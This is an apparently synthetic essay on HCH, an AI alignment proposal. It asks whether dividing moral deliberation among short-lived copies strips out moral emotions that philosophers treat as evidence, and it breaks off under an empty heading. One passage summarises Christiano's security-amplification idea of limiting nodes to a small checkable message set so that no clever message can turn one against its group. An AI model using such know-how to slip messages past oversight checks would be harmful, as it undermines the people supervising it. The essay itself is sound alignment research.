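# Moral emotions and short, divided deliberation in HCH

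## What HCH is and how little each person in it sees

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post that first appeared in January 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as an ideal that a trained machine might approximate. No one can assemble the copies, so in practice a model that imitates the person would have to stand in for each one.

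Most versions of HCH give each person limited time and a narrow question, often with no hint of what the answer is for. This may matter when the original question is moral, because people judging a moral question usually feel something about it, such as pity for whoever stands to lose or anger at a broken promise. Some philosophers treat these feelings as evidence about what is right. If short, divided work weakens them, the tree of copies may reach verdicts that the same person would reject after considering the whole case. No published study appears to have measured moral emotion in HCH itself, so most of the evidence comes indirectly from psychology experiments in other settings.

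### How the tree answers a question

Christiano's definition starts with a man, Hugh, and a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. When Hugh asks the machine something, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy. Let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M. HCH is a machine M such that M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every Q.

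This looks circular, and readers of the post asked where the copying stops. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on how Hugh behaves. Hugh answers a question himself if he can. If he can't, he splits it into smaller questions, asks the machine each one, and builds his answer from the replies. Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture that Hugh could prove if he had lemmas A, B and C. He asks for those, and the copy who receives A may need to ask for three smaller lemmas first. Eventually some copy gets a lemma he can prove outright, and each copy passes his proof back to the one who asked for it. (A copy who gets stuck can report that too.) If Hugh merely forwarded every question unchanged, the copies would pass it on forever and none would work on it. Christiano conceded to another commenter that when the chain of questions never ends, more than one machine satisfies the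 definition, and that ruling out a bad one would take extra work.

Each person answering one question is a node. The top node receives the original question and gives the final answer. Every other node receives a subquestion and sends back a subanswer, and in the basic version the nodes exchange nothing else. Each node is a copy that starts fresh, with nothing carried over from earlier work.

Such a tree can hold a huge amount of thought although nobody in it thinks for long. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could start without calculus and work out general relativity, at least if nodes could pass along references to material too long to copy out. He added that most people were less optimistic.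 So was cousin_it, who pointed out that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

Christiano meant HCH to specify precisely what he called "a human's enlightened judgment". He knew of no better way to do this, though he granted that HCH had plenty of problems, and he hoped for good results only from a person who was "suitably prudent and wise". The tree should therefore give the answer that the person would reach on full reflection, a standard that can be stated without settling which moral theory is true. Suppose that Hugh, thinking a hard case through at leisure, would be moved by it and would want to be. A tree of Hughs who are never moved then leaves out part of his judgment and fails this standard. Hugh might also conclude, on reflection, that his pity had been misleading him. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on divided thinking, said in a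 2018 talk that the aim was to capture reasoning people would endorse, which need not be the reasoning they use from day to day. He expected that making each step explicit "will necessarily change how people think".

### From a few days to ten words

Christiano's post sets no limit on how long Hugh may think. Other descriptions set time limits, which vary widely. In an earlier account of what he called "considered judgment", Christiano imagined spending a few days on each question, which could be a file of up to a gigabyte. He could run experiments and talk to friends during that time. He wrote that answers produced in a few seconds would not be reasonable.

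In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders gives a "high-bandwidth overseer" 15 minutes to a day. This is his term for a node who may read as much of the material as the time allows. In the thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, each person has 15 minutes and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies, each of whom also experiences 15 minutes. This way of making a more capable question-answerer out of many copies of one agent is called amplification.

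Ought also tried short shifts with real people. In its Relay experiments, participants took turns at a mathematical programming puzzle, ten minutes each, and left notes for whoever came next. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against divided work, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, the average puzzle got only about 70 minutes of work, and the participants were a queue of strangers rather than a tree of copies. In a separate series that did use a tree, most nodes had 90 seconds each to help answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. The group took at least an hour or two on questions that take one person five to ten minutes. Ought came to think that the time limit made people frantic and that it would be better to limit the text instead, for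 example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace.

Christiano proposed a much tighter limit on text for safety. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he worried that some message, perhaps a clever argument, could turn a node against the group it is supposed to help. His remedy is to let nodes read only messages from a set small enough to check. Ten people who each write a test message every 30 seconds get through about two million a year. Christiano thought a search that favours suspicious messages would make it feasible to test whether 100 million random ones contained an attack. He felt fairly safe with a set of that size (10⁸) and unsafe with 10³⁰, but did not know at what size between them it would become unsafe.

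Saunders converted these numbers into lengths of English text. A set of 10⁸ corresponds to messages of about ten words, and 10³⁰ to about 38. He calls a node under such a rule a low-bandwidth overseer. Christiano considered the larger size unsafe, so a tree built to his standard would have to keep messages below about 38 words. A node can pass on longer material, but only without looking at it. The limit applies to both the question a node receives and the subanswers it gets back.

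### A care home and a dental queue

In a hypothetical case, a city is thinking of closing a care home where twelve people live. The city promised them that they could stay for life. The money saved would give 40,000 other people slightly shorter waits for minor dental care. The city asks the tree whether to close the home, and the top node divides the question.

| Subquestion | What the node reads | What the node does not see |
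|---|---|---|
| How many people would get dental care sooner? | Patient lists and a sum of money | That the money comes from closing a home |
| How much would a slightly shorter wait help one patient? | Waiting times and types of treatment | The number of patients, and who pays for the change |
| How many people live in the home? | A register with twelve names | The promise, and the reason for counting |
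| How badly does a forced move affect a care-home resident? | Research on relocation | These twelve residents |
| What did the city promise? | The wording of the promise | The people who relied on it, and the plan to break it |

Each of these nodes can do its work honestly and well. The top node then reads five short subanswers and learns, in outline, everything that matters: how many people gain or lose, by how much in each case, and what the city promised. But it has not read a letter from a resident or learned anyone's name. The top node could instead give one node the entire file, but tighter limits on time and text make that harder.

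English judges once decided a similar dispute. In 1993 a health authority moved eight seriously disabled patients, with their consent, to a new facility, Mardon House, after assuring them that they could live there "for as long as they chose". In 1998 it decided to close the facility, as Clayton (2003) recounts in *Legitimate Expectations, Policy, and the Principle of Consistency*. One of the patients, Miss Coughlan, challenged the decision. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the Court of Appeal called the decision unfair because it frustrated her legitimate expectation of a home for life and no overriding public interest justified it. The judges accepted that a benefit to others could justify breaking the promise, but only if it was great enough to override the promise. That is hard to judge for a node that knows only about the benefit.

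### What a node might feel, and what it might conclude

A moral emotion presents something as morally significant. Someone who pictures a resident packing up her room may feel empathy, someone who thinks about the city having given its word may feel indignation, and the official who signed the promise may feel guilt. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defines moral emotions as those that concern the welfare of society, or at least of people other than the one who is judging. A typical moral emotion arises easily even in a person with no stake in the matter, and it inclines that person to help others or to uphold the social order. Haidt notes that reading about an injustice or seeing a photograph of a suffering child can be enough. So a node's position as a stranger at a desk does not by itself rule out moral emotion. Whether the node feels any depends largely on whether the text it receives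 still describes an injustice or a suffering person.

Psychologists disagree about how much these emotions affect moral judgment. The handbook chapter *Moral Emotions* (2025) classifies anger, guilt, compassion and empathy as moral emotions based on whether moral events trigger them and whether they benefit the community. According to the chapter, the evidence mainly supports an association between emotions and moral judgments, with less support for the claims that emotions amplify those judgments or turn neutral acts into moral ones. This matters for HCH because, if emotions only accompany judgments, a tree without them would still give the same answer.

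Affective engagement means feeling a moral emotion about the case at hand, as opposed to knowing that the emotion would be apt. One node might write that "the residents would be frightened, and rightly angry" while feeling close to nothing, and another might write the same words in distress. The top node would receive the same subanswer from both and could not tell which of them was distressed.

An aggregative verdict is one that a person reaches by summing gains and losses across people, so that many small gains can outweigh a few grave losses. Someone who decides to close the home because 40,000 slightly shorter waits add up to more than twelve broken promises has reached an aggregative verdict. Someone who keeps it open because no number of quicker fillings could justify the evictions is refusing to aggregate. A person could also do the sum and find that the home should stay open, and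 that verdict would still be aggregative. People disagree about whether aggregating is the right way to decide, and the example is neutral on that question.

### Time, wording and the whole case

A tree could leave its nodes unmoved in several ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

Time is the most obvious limit. A person in HCH might have the full file, including letters from the residents, but only ten minutes to answer, and could easily spend all ten looking for the relevant figures. If time were the only limit, giving each person more of it would solve the problem.

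A node asked in abstract terms how badly a forced move affects a care-home resident could spend a whole day on the question and still have nobody in particular to feel for. Short messages encourage abstract wording because names and circumstances take up space. The question "What did the city promise the residents of the home?" is already ten words long.

Even a node with plenty of time and vivid material may not see the whole case. To feel indignant at the closure, a person has to connect the promise, the people who relied on it and the plan to break it, and in the table different nodes hold these facts. The secure design in *Universality and Security Amplification* is meant to keep nodes ignorant in this way. By Christiano's rough measure, when a node splits a question into 16 parts, someone who sees one part should have no better than a one-in-32 chance of guessing the original. The node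 that counts the twelve residents should not be able to work out that anyone wants to close their home. Christiano accepts that a tree run this way loses some abilities. Saunders, who credits the point to the commentator Wei Dai, explains that people have implicit knowledge that helps them when they see a whole task, and some of it is lost when the task is divided. A sense that something about a case is wrong may well be knowledge of this kind.

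An experiment with film reviews suggests what people miss when they see only part of an argument. In Ought (2020), experts read entire reviews by Roger Ebert and made a claim about each, supported by subclaims and short quotations. Judges then rated single steps of these arguments without seeing the other steps. Under one scoring rule, they wrongly rejected 12 of 24 true claims, and in six of those the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree of subclaims. For example, one review had a paragraph about the petty cruelties that wear down Ruth, a decent woman, such as a stranger in a bar giving away the plot of her book. No single sentence in it conveys much about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. The judges also wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.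 Ought expected larger trees to handle such nuances better but had not yet tested that. The judges were rating claims about films, and Ought did not measure what they felt.

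## The view that moral emotions are evidence

Epistemic sentimentalists hold that suitable emotions help justify moral beliefs. On their view, someone in the tree who reads about the care home and feels nothing has missed something about the case, and so has less evidence for judging it. The alternative is that she may only have avoided a distraction.

### Where reasons run out

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because he needs his health for work, and he works for money, which buys him pleasure. When asked why he wants pleasure, he has no further reason to give. Hume concluded that some things must be desirable for their own sake, because they agree with human feeling.

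In *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, Kauppinen (2013) starts from this passage and finds a similar stopping point in moral argument. Someone who wants the city to keep the home open can cite the promise, and then the people who relied on it. If a critic grants all that and still asks why it would be wrong to let those people down, the advocate has no more reasons to offer. She can only present the case in a different light, or show how her verdict fits with other things she and the critic both believe.

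Hume and Adam Smith both explained moral feeling through what they called sympathy, which is close to what we now call empathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Hume thought that a person picks up someone else's feeling by association with its causes and effects. Smith thought that she imagines herself in the other person's position and compares what she feels there with what the other person seems to feel. To judge whether an act deserves blame, she imagines being the people it hurt, to see if she shares their resentment, and being the person who did it, to see if she shares their motives. Applying Smith's method to the care home would mean imagining being a resident, and also being the official who wants to close it.

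Hume and Smith didn't trust raw feeling, because they knew that people feel more for those who are near or similar to them. Hume asked how a case looks from a "common point of view" that anyone could share, and Smith asked whether an informed, impartial spectator could go along with the feeling.

### Causing a judgment and justifying it

The encyclopedia retells a story about J., a handyman in a French seaside town. J. spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew, work that would normally have cost more than 600 euros. The neighbour ate lunch with his wife and offered J. nothing. A few days later, the neighbour suggested they take a scuba course together for about 150 euros. J. said he would love to but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone.

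Most readers feel something against the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. Some sentimentalists claim that the feeling causes the thought. Haidt, for example, holds that quick gut reactions cause most moral judgments. Epistemic sentimentalists claim that the feeling helps to justify the thought. Either claim could be true without the other. A reader's bad mood might lead her to condemn the neighbour without being evidence against him, and a feeling might be good evidence even if most people reach their verdicts in some other way.

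The absence of emotion is a loss of evidence only if emotions can justify moral judgments. If emotions only cause them, a tree of unmoved people might give different answers from a person who is moved, and its answers might even be better.

### How a feeling could justify a belief

When a tomato looks red to someone, she has a reason to believe it is red. The reason is defeasible, meaning it can give way to other evidence, for instance if she notices a red lamp shining on the tomato. On the perceptual model of emotion, someone who feels indignant about the closure has a defeasible reason of the same kind to believe the city is wronging the residents.

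Kauppinen develops this model with a visual illusion. In a picture of a chequerboard, two squares have exactly the same shade of grey, but one looks lighter. People who know this still see a difference, so the appearance is not a belief. It arises without reasoning and inclines the viewer to believe that the squares differ. Kauppinen thinks that moral intuitions are appearances too. Torture can seem wrong even to a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences and believes that torture is sometimes justified. He then applies the general principle that if something appears to a person to be so, she has some justification for believing it, unless she has sufficient reason to doubt the appearance. She need not first prove that her appearances are reliable.

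Some philosophers accept all this and say that moral intuitions are intellectual, like the intuition that nothing can be blue and yellow all over. Kauppinen objects that moral intuitions often grip people and move them to act. He finds the arguments against giving money to beggars fairly convincing, but when he passes a beggar in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels a pull to do it. He concludes that moral intuitions consist of emotions, because emotions can both present things as being a certain way and motivate people to act.

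An emotion is moral only if the person who feels it expects everyone else to share it. When a driver cuts in front of Kauppinen, his anger is moral because he expects everyone to share his reaction. He also resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but that resentment isn't moral because he doesn't expect anyone else to feel it.

On this account, the feeling presents the situation to the person. Someone who grieves for a grandfather experiences the death as a loss. Kauppinen says that if she believed it was a loss but felt nothing, she would be rather like a colour-blind person who believes that something is red. Her belief could still be true and well supported. The node who feels almost nothing while writing that the residents would be "rightly angry" is in the same position.

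Kauppinen has to explain how people make moral judgments calmly. He allows for "calm passions", which are emotions too faint to notice easily. He also imagines that after reading 468 times about someone pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, he might feel nothing. He would no longer have the intuition that the push is wrong, but he might still be inclined to believe it. He thinks such leftover inclinations justify beliefs more weakly than intuitions do. A node that feels nothing could therefore retain some of the evidence.

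Kauppinen grants that emotions can be "fickle, partial, ill-informed", and that mood, hurry and the wording of a case can distort them. He trusts them most when a person has the facts right, has imagined being in the position of everyone involved and has set aside her earlier feelings about them. Nodes would find these conditions hard to meet, since one who reads only the residents' letters has not imagined waiting for a dentist, and one with ten minutes is in a hurry. Even a strong feeling in such a node would be weak evidence by this standard. Adding a moving letter to a subquestion would not fix this, because the node needs to know about everyone the decision affects.

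### A utilitarian watches *Roots*

Hutton's *Moral Experience* uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Werner. Fred, a utilitarian, has thought carefully about slavery and decided that its benefits could justify it in a few unusual cases. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America, and gives up utilitarianism because slavery now strikes him as obviously wrong.

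Hutton argues that Fred did not reason his way to the new belief, since he had already worked out what his principles implied. Hutton then varies the case to find out what changed Fred's mind. Barney starts with Fred's beliefs and understands what the characters think and feel, but he lacks emotional empathy and watches unmoved. Hutton sees no reason to expect Barney to give up his theory. Wilma, who has ordinary emotions, reads the novel the series is based on and changes her mind just as Fred did, although she never sees or hears the events. Because the change of mind occurs with the emotion and not without it, Hutton concludes that the emotion is the moral experience.

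Wilma's case is encouraging for HCH because nodes work mostly from text. But she reads a whole novel, whereas a node under Christiano's tightest limits would read a few dozen words at most.

Fred and Barney are invented, and the argument depends on how plausible readers find them. Hutton does cite evidence that people like Barney struggle to make their own moral judgments without rules to apply. The thought experiment stipulates that Fred already knew the relevant facts, which rules out the explanation that *Roots* made him notice facts he had overlooked. Real viewers are less well informed. Hutton accepts that the series probably taught many white viewers about the psychological effects of slavery, and that they could have drawn new moral conclusions from those facts without feeling anything. An HCH tree might be able to collect such facts just as well.

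The case also leaves open whether Fred gained evidence. A skilful propaganda film could change his mind by making him angry, and few people would call that anger evidence. Hutton claims only that anyone who believes in moral experience should think it consists of emotion. He leaves the argument that emotions yield moral knowledge to later work.

### Emotions need reasons of their own

*Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness* (Cowan 2018) gives the example of James, who is overcome by guilt after telling colleagues at a Christmas party some intimate details about his partner. James can be asked to justify his guilt, whereas he has nothing to justify when a tomato looks red to him. He might answer that he broke his partner's trust. If he had no good reason to believe that he had revealed anything, his guilt would not justify the belief that he acted wrongly. Critics infer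 that guilt adds nothing to the belief behind it.

Epistemic sentimentalists have usually claimed that emotions give immediate justification, which depends on no other justified belief. Cowan is willing to give this up, but he keeps the claim that emotions are a "generative" source of justification. On this view, James must be justified in believing that he revealed the details, but his guilt can then justify the conclusion that he did wrong, even if he has no justified belief that revealing such details is wrong.

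This also explains why "Because I feel guilty" is a poor answer to someone who asks why an act was wrong. People usually mention the lie or the broken trust instead, and Cowan says we should expect this if guilt needs support from such facts. If someone then asks why breaking a partner's trust justifies guilt, the legitimate answer may be that it just does.

Cowan's defence fits one worry about HCH well. A node who counts twelve names and doesn't know about the promise has no grounds for indignation, so if she did feel indignant, the feeling would be worthless as evidence.

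He also concedes in a footnote that, unless the felt quality of an emotion is what justifies a judgment, an unemotional judgment might arise just as easily from the same facts and the person's background commitments. A calm top node might then read that the city promised twelve people a home for life and judge, with no less justification than an emotional one, that closing the home would wrong them.

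### Are emotions only shortcuts?

András Szigeti thinks that emotions are heuristics, or mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone using a heuristic to judge how dangerous flying is, for example, may think of the crashes she remembers and ignore the statistics. In *No Need to Get Emotional?*, Szigeti (2013) argues that people use guilt in a similar way, asking whether they feel guilty because that is easier than working out whether they did wrong.

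He grants that emotions are often right, that they can provide initial justification, and that people whose brain damage impairs emotion often reason badly about practical matters. But he denies that emotions are the final authority, because they fail in predictable situations. Guilt suits cases where one person visibly harms one or a few others. It weakens as more people contribute to a harm, and as the harm takes longer or spreads over more victims. People who pollute together may feel no guilt, even though their conduct can be as bad as an individual's wrongdoing.

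In the care home case, the reader's weak feeling for 40,000 dental patients may reflect a limit of the shortcut and be poor evidence of how much they matter. Many people also contribute to one decision in the tree, so a node who supplies one figure might feel no guilt about the closure, even if it is wrong.

Michael Brady raises a related objection in *Emotional Insight* (2013). He thinks emotions are valuable because they capture a person's attention and make her look for reasons. Once she finds the reasons, they justify her belief and she no longer needs the emotion, much as someone who can already see the fire no longer needs the smoke alarm. On this view, a top node that already knows about the promise loses nothing by being calm. But someone first has to ask what the city promised. If people ask because they feel uneasy about the plan, a top node that feels no unease may never send out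 that subquestion. So a tree without emotion could miss important facts even if Brady is right.

In *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, Milona (2016) replies to both critics by asking whether their objections would also work against perception. Szigeti points out that a person in a safety harness may still fear falling. She knows she is safe, so it seems reflection must have authority over her fear. Milona answers that one line in a drawing can still look longer than another after a viewer learns that they are equal. Nobody concludes from this that people could learn about the world without perception, because people use other perceptions to correct the misleading one.

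Milona thinks people correct emotions in the same way. A man strolling down a bike path gets angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move. He immediately decides his anger is misplaced, because he believes it is good to look out for other people's safety. Milona argues that this belief can itself rest on earlier emotional experiences. He has a similar answer about pollution. Nobody can see a proton, but physicists needed perception to learn about protons. Likewise, people may learn that pollution is wrong by combining what they know through emotion about human welfare with the idea that morality requires unselfish concern for it. Milona admits that sentimentalists still have to explain how this combining works.

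The reply shows that people can overrule an emotion without having an emotion-free source of moral knowledge, but not that emotions are accurate. People who disagree about the length of a line can measure it, while people who feel differently about the closure have no comparable test. Milona only supposes that people learn when to trust their feelings much as they learn when to trust their eyes. Debunking arguments, which are meant to discredit moral feelings by explaining where they come from, build on the lack of such a test.

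Milona's reply also creates a difficulty for anyone worried about HCH. The man on the bike path does not need to feel anything about safety at that moment, because he already has a belief that earlier feelings support. Each node is a copy of an adult who has years of experience of anger and guilt. If she has come to believe that a city should keep its promises to frail people, she can apply that belief without feeling anything. Hutton gives a similar explanation of Mr. Jaded, an imaginary teacher who always recognises rudeness but no longer feels anything about it. Jaded may be relying on principles or comparisons that he acquired when rudeness still made him angry.

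Such stored beliefs are not always good enough. Fred's beliefs led him to defend slavery in some cases, and only a fresh emotional response overturned them. If the sentimentalists are right, fresh emotional responses matter most when a person's existing principles are mistaken or do not cover the case.

In a later paper, *The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism* (2022), Szigeti argues that emotions can justify evaluative beliefs and may even be privileged in some sense, though not uniquely so. He also argues that emotions and judgments pick out different but correlated kinds of evaluative properties. If so, a tree that relied on calm judgment alone could miss properties that emotions pick out, even though emotion is not the final authority.

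### What a moved reader might notice about the care home

Suppose one node does receive the whole file and has time to read it. The file contains a letter from a resident who expected to spend the rest of her life in the home. The research on relocation may give average effects on health, but empathy might help the reader appreciate how bad it would be for this woman to lose her room and the people down the corridor. Smith's method would then require the reader to imagine being a dental patient, and the reader would find something to care about there too, though less. Empathy could help the reader compare one resident with one patient, but it would not settle whether 40,000 small benefits can outweigh twelve large losses.

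Indignation, by contrast, concerns wrongdoing. When the city breaks its word and closes the home, the reader may feel indignant, and it then appears to her that the city is wronging the residents as well as harming them. If a fire destroyed the home, the residents would lose as much and she might pity them as much, but she would have nobody to resent. A list of gains and losses would miss this difference unless somebody thought to include the broken promise. The feeling is open to correction. If she learned that the promise had always depended on funding and that the residents knew it, she would have reason to doubt her indignation.

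Guilt is about a person's own conduct, so it best suits the official who signed the promise. A node could feel it only by imagining herself as that official or thinking of herself as sharing in the decision. Guilt moves people to apologise and make amends. If the official felt guilty while recommending closure, that would be some evidence that the city owed the residents something, such as an equally good home elsewhere, even if closing this one was right. But guilt is easy to misread. Szigeti discusses the heroine of *Sophie's Choice*, whom the Nazis force to choose which of her two children will live. She may feel guilty although she is not to blame, and in such a case it can be hard to tell guilt from regret.

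### The argument about HCH

The philosophers in this debate write about individual people and do not discuss trees of copies. The argument that HCH loses moral evidence has to be assembled from parts, some from philosophy and some from psychology. It has four premises:

1. Moral emotions are evidence about what is right.
2. People in HCH feel these emotions less than the same person would when considering the whole case.
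3. Nothing else in the tree supplies the same evidence.
4. The missing evidence would mostly have counted against aggregative verdicts.

If all four are true, HCH will tend to give more aggregative verdicts than the person would reach on full reflection, and so will fail the standard Christiano set for it.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a tree could lose evidence. Suppose people who read a whole file feel indignant about 80% of the plans that wrong someone and 20% of the plans that wrong no one. A reader who starts out thinking a plan is equally likely to be of either kind should become 80% confident that it wrongs someone if she feels indignant, and 20% confident if she feels calm. Now suppose narrow questions leave every node calm whatever the plan is. Their calm is then no evidence either way, so the person at the top node should stay at 50%. But she might easily overlook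 this, and if she reasons that five people worked on the plan and none was troubled, she may drop to 20% or lower without having learned anything.

The claim that emotions are evidence can be modest here. Emotions need only have some weight, which other considerations can override. Szigeti accepts that much, but philosophers who think that emotions mostly distort moral judgment would reject even this.

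Whether people in HCH would feel less is a psychological question without an obvious answer. Szigeti cites findings that people rely more on emotional assessments under time pressure, so short time alone might not produce detached answers. But this would not help a person whose question gives her nothing to feel anything about.

The claim that nothing else in the tree supplies the same evidence is more vulnerable. Facts might supply it, and so might principles that a node learned from earlier emotions. In the modest version of his theory, Kauppinen allows that some moral intuitions may be unemotional. In a bolder version, an act is wrong if people who successfully took up the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it. Wrongness would then resemble funniness. A person with no sense of humour can believe that *The Simpsons* is funny because others have told her, but nothing in it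 will strike her as funny. People in a tree who felt no moral emotions would likewise have to infer what is wrong or take someone's word for it. Those who reject this account of wrongness can still defend a much narrower claim, limited to cases like Fred's, where a person's existing principles fail.

Even if evidence is lost, verdicts need not shift in one direction. Pity for a child with toothache could favour closing the home, and a tree that lost feelings on both sides would be less accurate but not biased. A lean towards aggregation follows only if people feel more strongly about a broken promise to twelve residents than about small benefits to 40,000 strangers. Szigeti's account of guilt makes this pattern plausible. It also gives critics a reason to welcome the lean, since they can say the feelings were already biased towards small groups.

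## The view that detachment improves moral judgment

Critics of moral emotion can defend HCH by comparing it to anonymous marking. Universities hide students' names so that examiners cannot favour students they like. Likewise, the node who estimates how badly a forced move affects a care-home resident has never heard of the twelve residents, so she cannot inflate the figure out of pity for them. Nor can the node who estimates the value of a shorter dental wait distort that figure out of anger at the city. If such feelings are mostly noise, a tree of calm people with narrow questions keeps them out of the estimates, and the top node gets less distorted figures than someone who began by reading the residents' letters.

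These critics reject the first premise of the argument about HCH, that moral emotions are evidence about what is right. If they are correct, a person who reflected fully would discount her own pity and indignation, and an HCH tree whose members felt no such emotions would come closer to Christiano's standard than a reader who felt them.

### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the case against moral emotion grew out of sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say she should. In another, she is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large stranger in front of it. Most people say she should not push him, although this too would kill one person to save five.

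Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies both answers. One proposal is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while throwing the switch uses no one. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer (2005) describes a counterexample in which the switch sends the trolley around a loop that leads back to the five. The trolley stops only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. His death is the means of saving the five, yet most people still approve of throwing the switch.

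The psychologist Joshua Greene set out to explain the two answers without justifying them. According to his dual-process model, moral judgments come from two processes that can lead to different answers. The thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response against the act. A second, more reasoned process weighs harms and benefits and favours saving the greater number. Throwing a switch arouses little emotion, so the second process usually prevails. Greene links the emotional process to deontological judgments, which treat some acts as wrong even when they would do the most good, and the reasoned process to consequentialist judgments, which favour the best overall result.

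Greene and his colleagues tested this by giving people about 60 short dilemmas in a brain scanner. According to Selim Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), they classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and the harm did not come from redirecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with abstract reasoning and problem solving. The samples were small, with nine people in each of the first two experiments and 32 more in a later one, but studies of patients with brain damage also support the model.

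Greene originally described the emotional process as fast and the reasoned one as slow. He reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 to reject one. But almost everyone quickly said no to some of his questions, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building. Without such questions, the difference was no longer reliable. Greene (2009) accepted that critics had refuted his interpretation of these response times, though he thought other evidence still supported the model. He has since dropped the claim that either response starts before the other, so the model no longer implies that a hurried node will answer emotionally.

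The footbridge dilemma also allows no compromise, whereas a city could compromise by closing the home and moving all twelve residents together to another one. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue that no version of the dual-process model can explain how people reach rational compromises in moral dilemmas.

### From explaining a judgment to debunking it

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that its source has little to do with whether it is true. Singer builds one on Greene's findings. For most of human evolution, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing. They evolved a strong emotional reaction to this violence, but not to railway switches, which have existed for only a couple of centuries. If this explains why people judge the two cases differently, their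 judgments depend on whether the killing uses an ancient method or a modern one. Singer thinks this difference has no moral importance and concludes that it would be right to push the stranger. Greene makes a similar argument. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* quotes his description of up-close harm as a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history".

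Singer also uses a story that Haidt told his research participants. A brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story rules these out, and finally say that they just know it is wrong. Kauppinen treats running out of reasons as the normal end of a moral argument. To Singer, it suggests that people's judgment never came from the reasons they gave, and that they were defending a gut reaction.

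One objection is that utilitarians need intuitions too, if only the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Singer replies that evolution gave people love for their relatives and for those who return favours, but no general love of humanity, so an equal concern for all strangers' lives is unlikely to be an evolved reaction. He suggests that it may instead be a rational intuition, like the axiom of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Singer admits that it is hard even to say what gives a moral judgment a rational basis, and he calls his paper a sketch.

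Singer's evolutionary account also applies to the care home. Monkeys that groom each other do better if they can recognise and punish those who never return the favour, and he traces human indignation to the same need. A reader's anger at a city that breaks its promise could be an inherited reaction to cheats. The account would also explain why she pities twelve people with names but feels little for 40,000 dental patients, since no early human group was that large.

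Even if all this is right and she should set both feelings aside, she still has no verdict. The trolley cases involve a choice between five deaths and one, whereas the city has to compare thousands of small benefits with twelve grave losses. Someone could consistently accept Sidgwick's axiom, which implies that a patient matters as much as a resident, and deny that enough slightly shorter waits add up to more than a lost home.

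### Does the argument need the brain scans?

Berker thinks that the brain scans contribute nothing to the best version of the debunking argument. He rejects the version on which emotions are bad guides and reasoning is a good one, because that is the point in dispute. Besides, Greene's team found that activity in one region associated with emotion predicted *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. He also rejects the version on which deontological intuitions are mere products of evolution, because the ability to do arithmetic and the preference for five lives over one presumably have an evolutionary basis too.

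A third version is that emotions are unreliable shortcuts. Berker objects that nobody can call a moral shortcut unreliable without already knowing some of the right answers. Szigeti's example of polluters who feel too little guilt also has this problem, because it works only for readers who already agree that polluting together can be seriously wrong.

The remaining claim is that deontological intuitions respond to features that do not matter morally, such as physical closeness. Berker points out that no brain scan could show that closeness doesn't matter. People have to decide that by thinking about it. Once they have, a judgment that depends on closeness is equally doubtful whether it was emotional or calm.

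Berker also doubts that people are responding to closeness. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. Pushing it is violent and hands-on, yet Kamm judges it permissible. Joshua May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, adds that in experiments people respond less to pushing as such than to pushing that is intentional or is a means to an end. Utilitarians and their opponents already disagree about whether those features matter morally, so a utilitarian can't settle the dispute by calling them irrelevant too. Berker notes that the opponents can also make the reverse argument, that people who add up benefits are overlooking the separateness of persons, meaning roughly that a gain to one person does not make up for another's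 loss.

Berker has shown that critics must say what a feeling responds to and then defend the claim that this feature is morally irrelevant, though this doesn't establish that moral emotions are reliable. In the care home case, the answer may differ from one feeling to the next. A reader's indignation responds to a broken promise, and few people think promises are morally irrelevant. Greene's personal dilemmas concern bodily harm, so they don't test this kind of indignation. Her pity may respond partly to how frail the residents are, which is morally relevant, and partly to how well one of them writes, which isn't. May accepts selective debunking of this sort but rejects attempts to discredit whole classes of moral intuition at once. HCH isn't selective, because a node who never learns about the case won't feel the indignation or be swayed by the good writing.

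### Empathy as a spotlight

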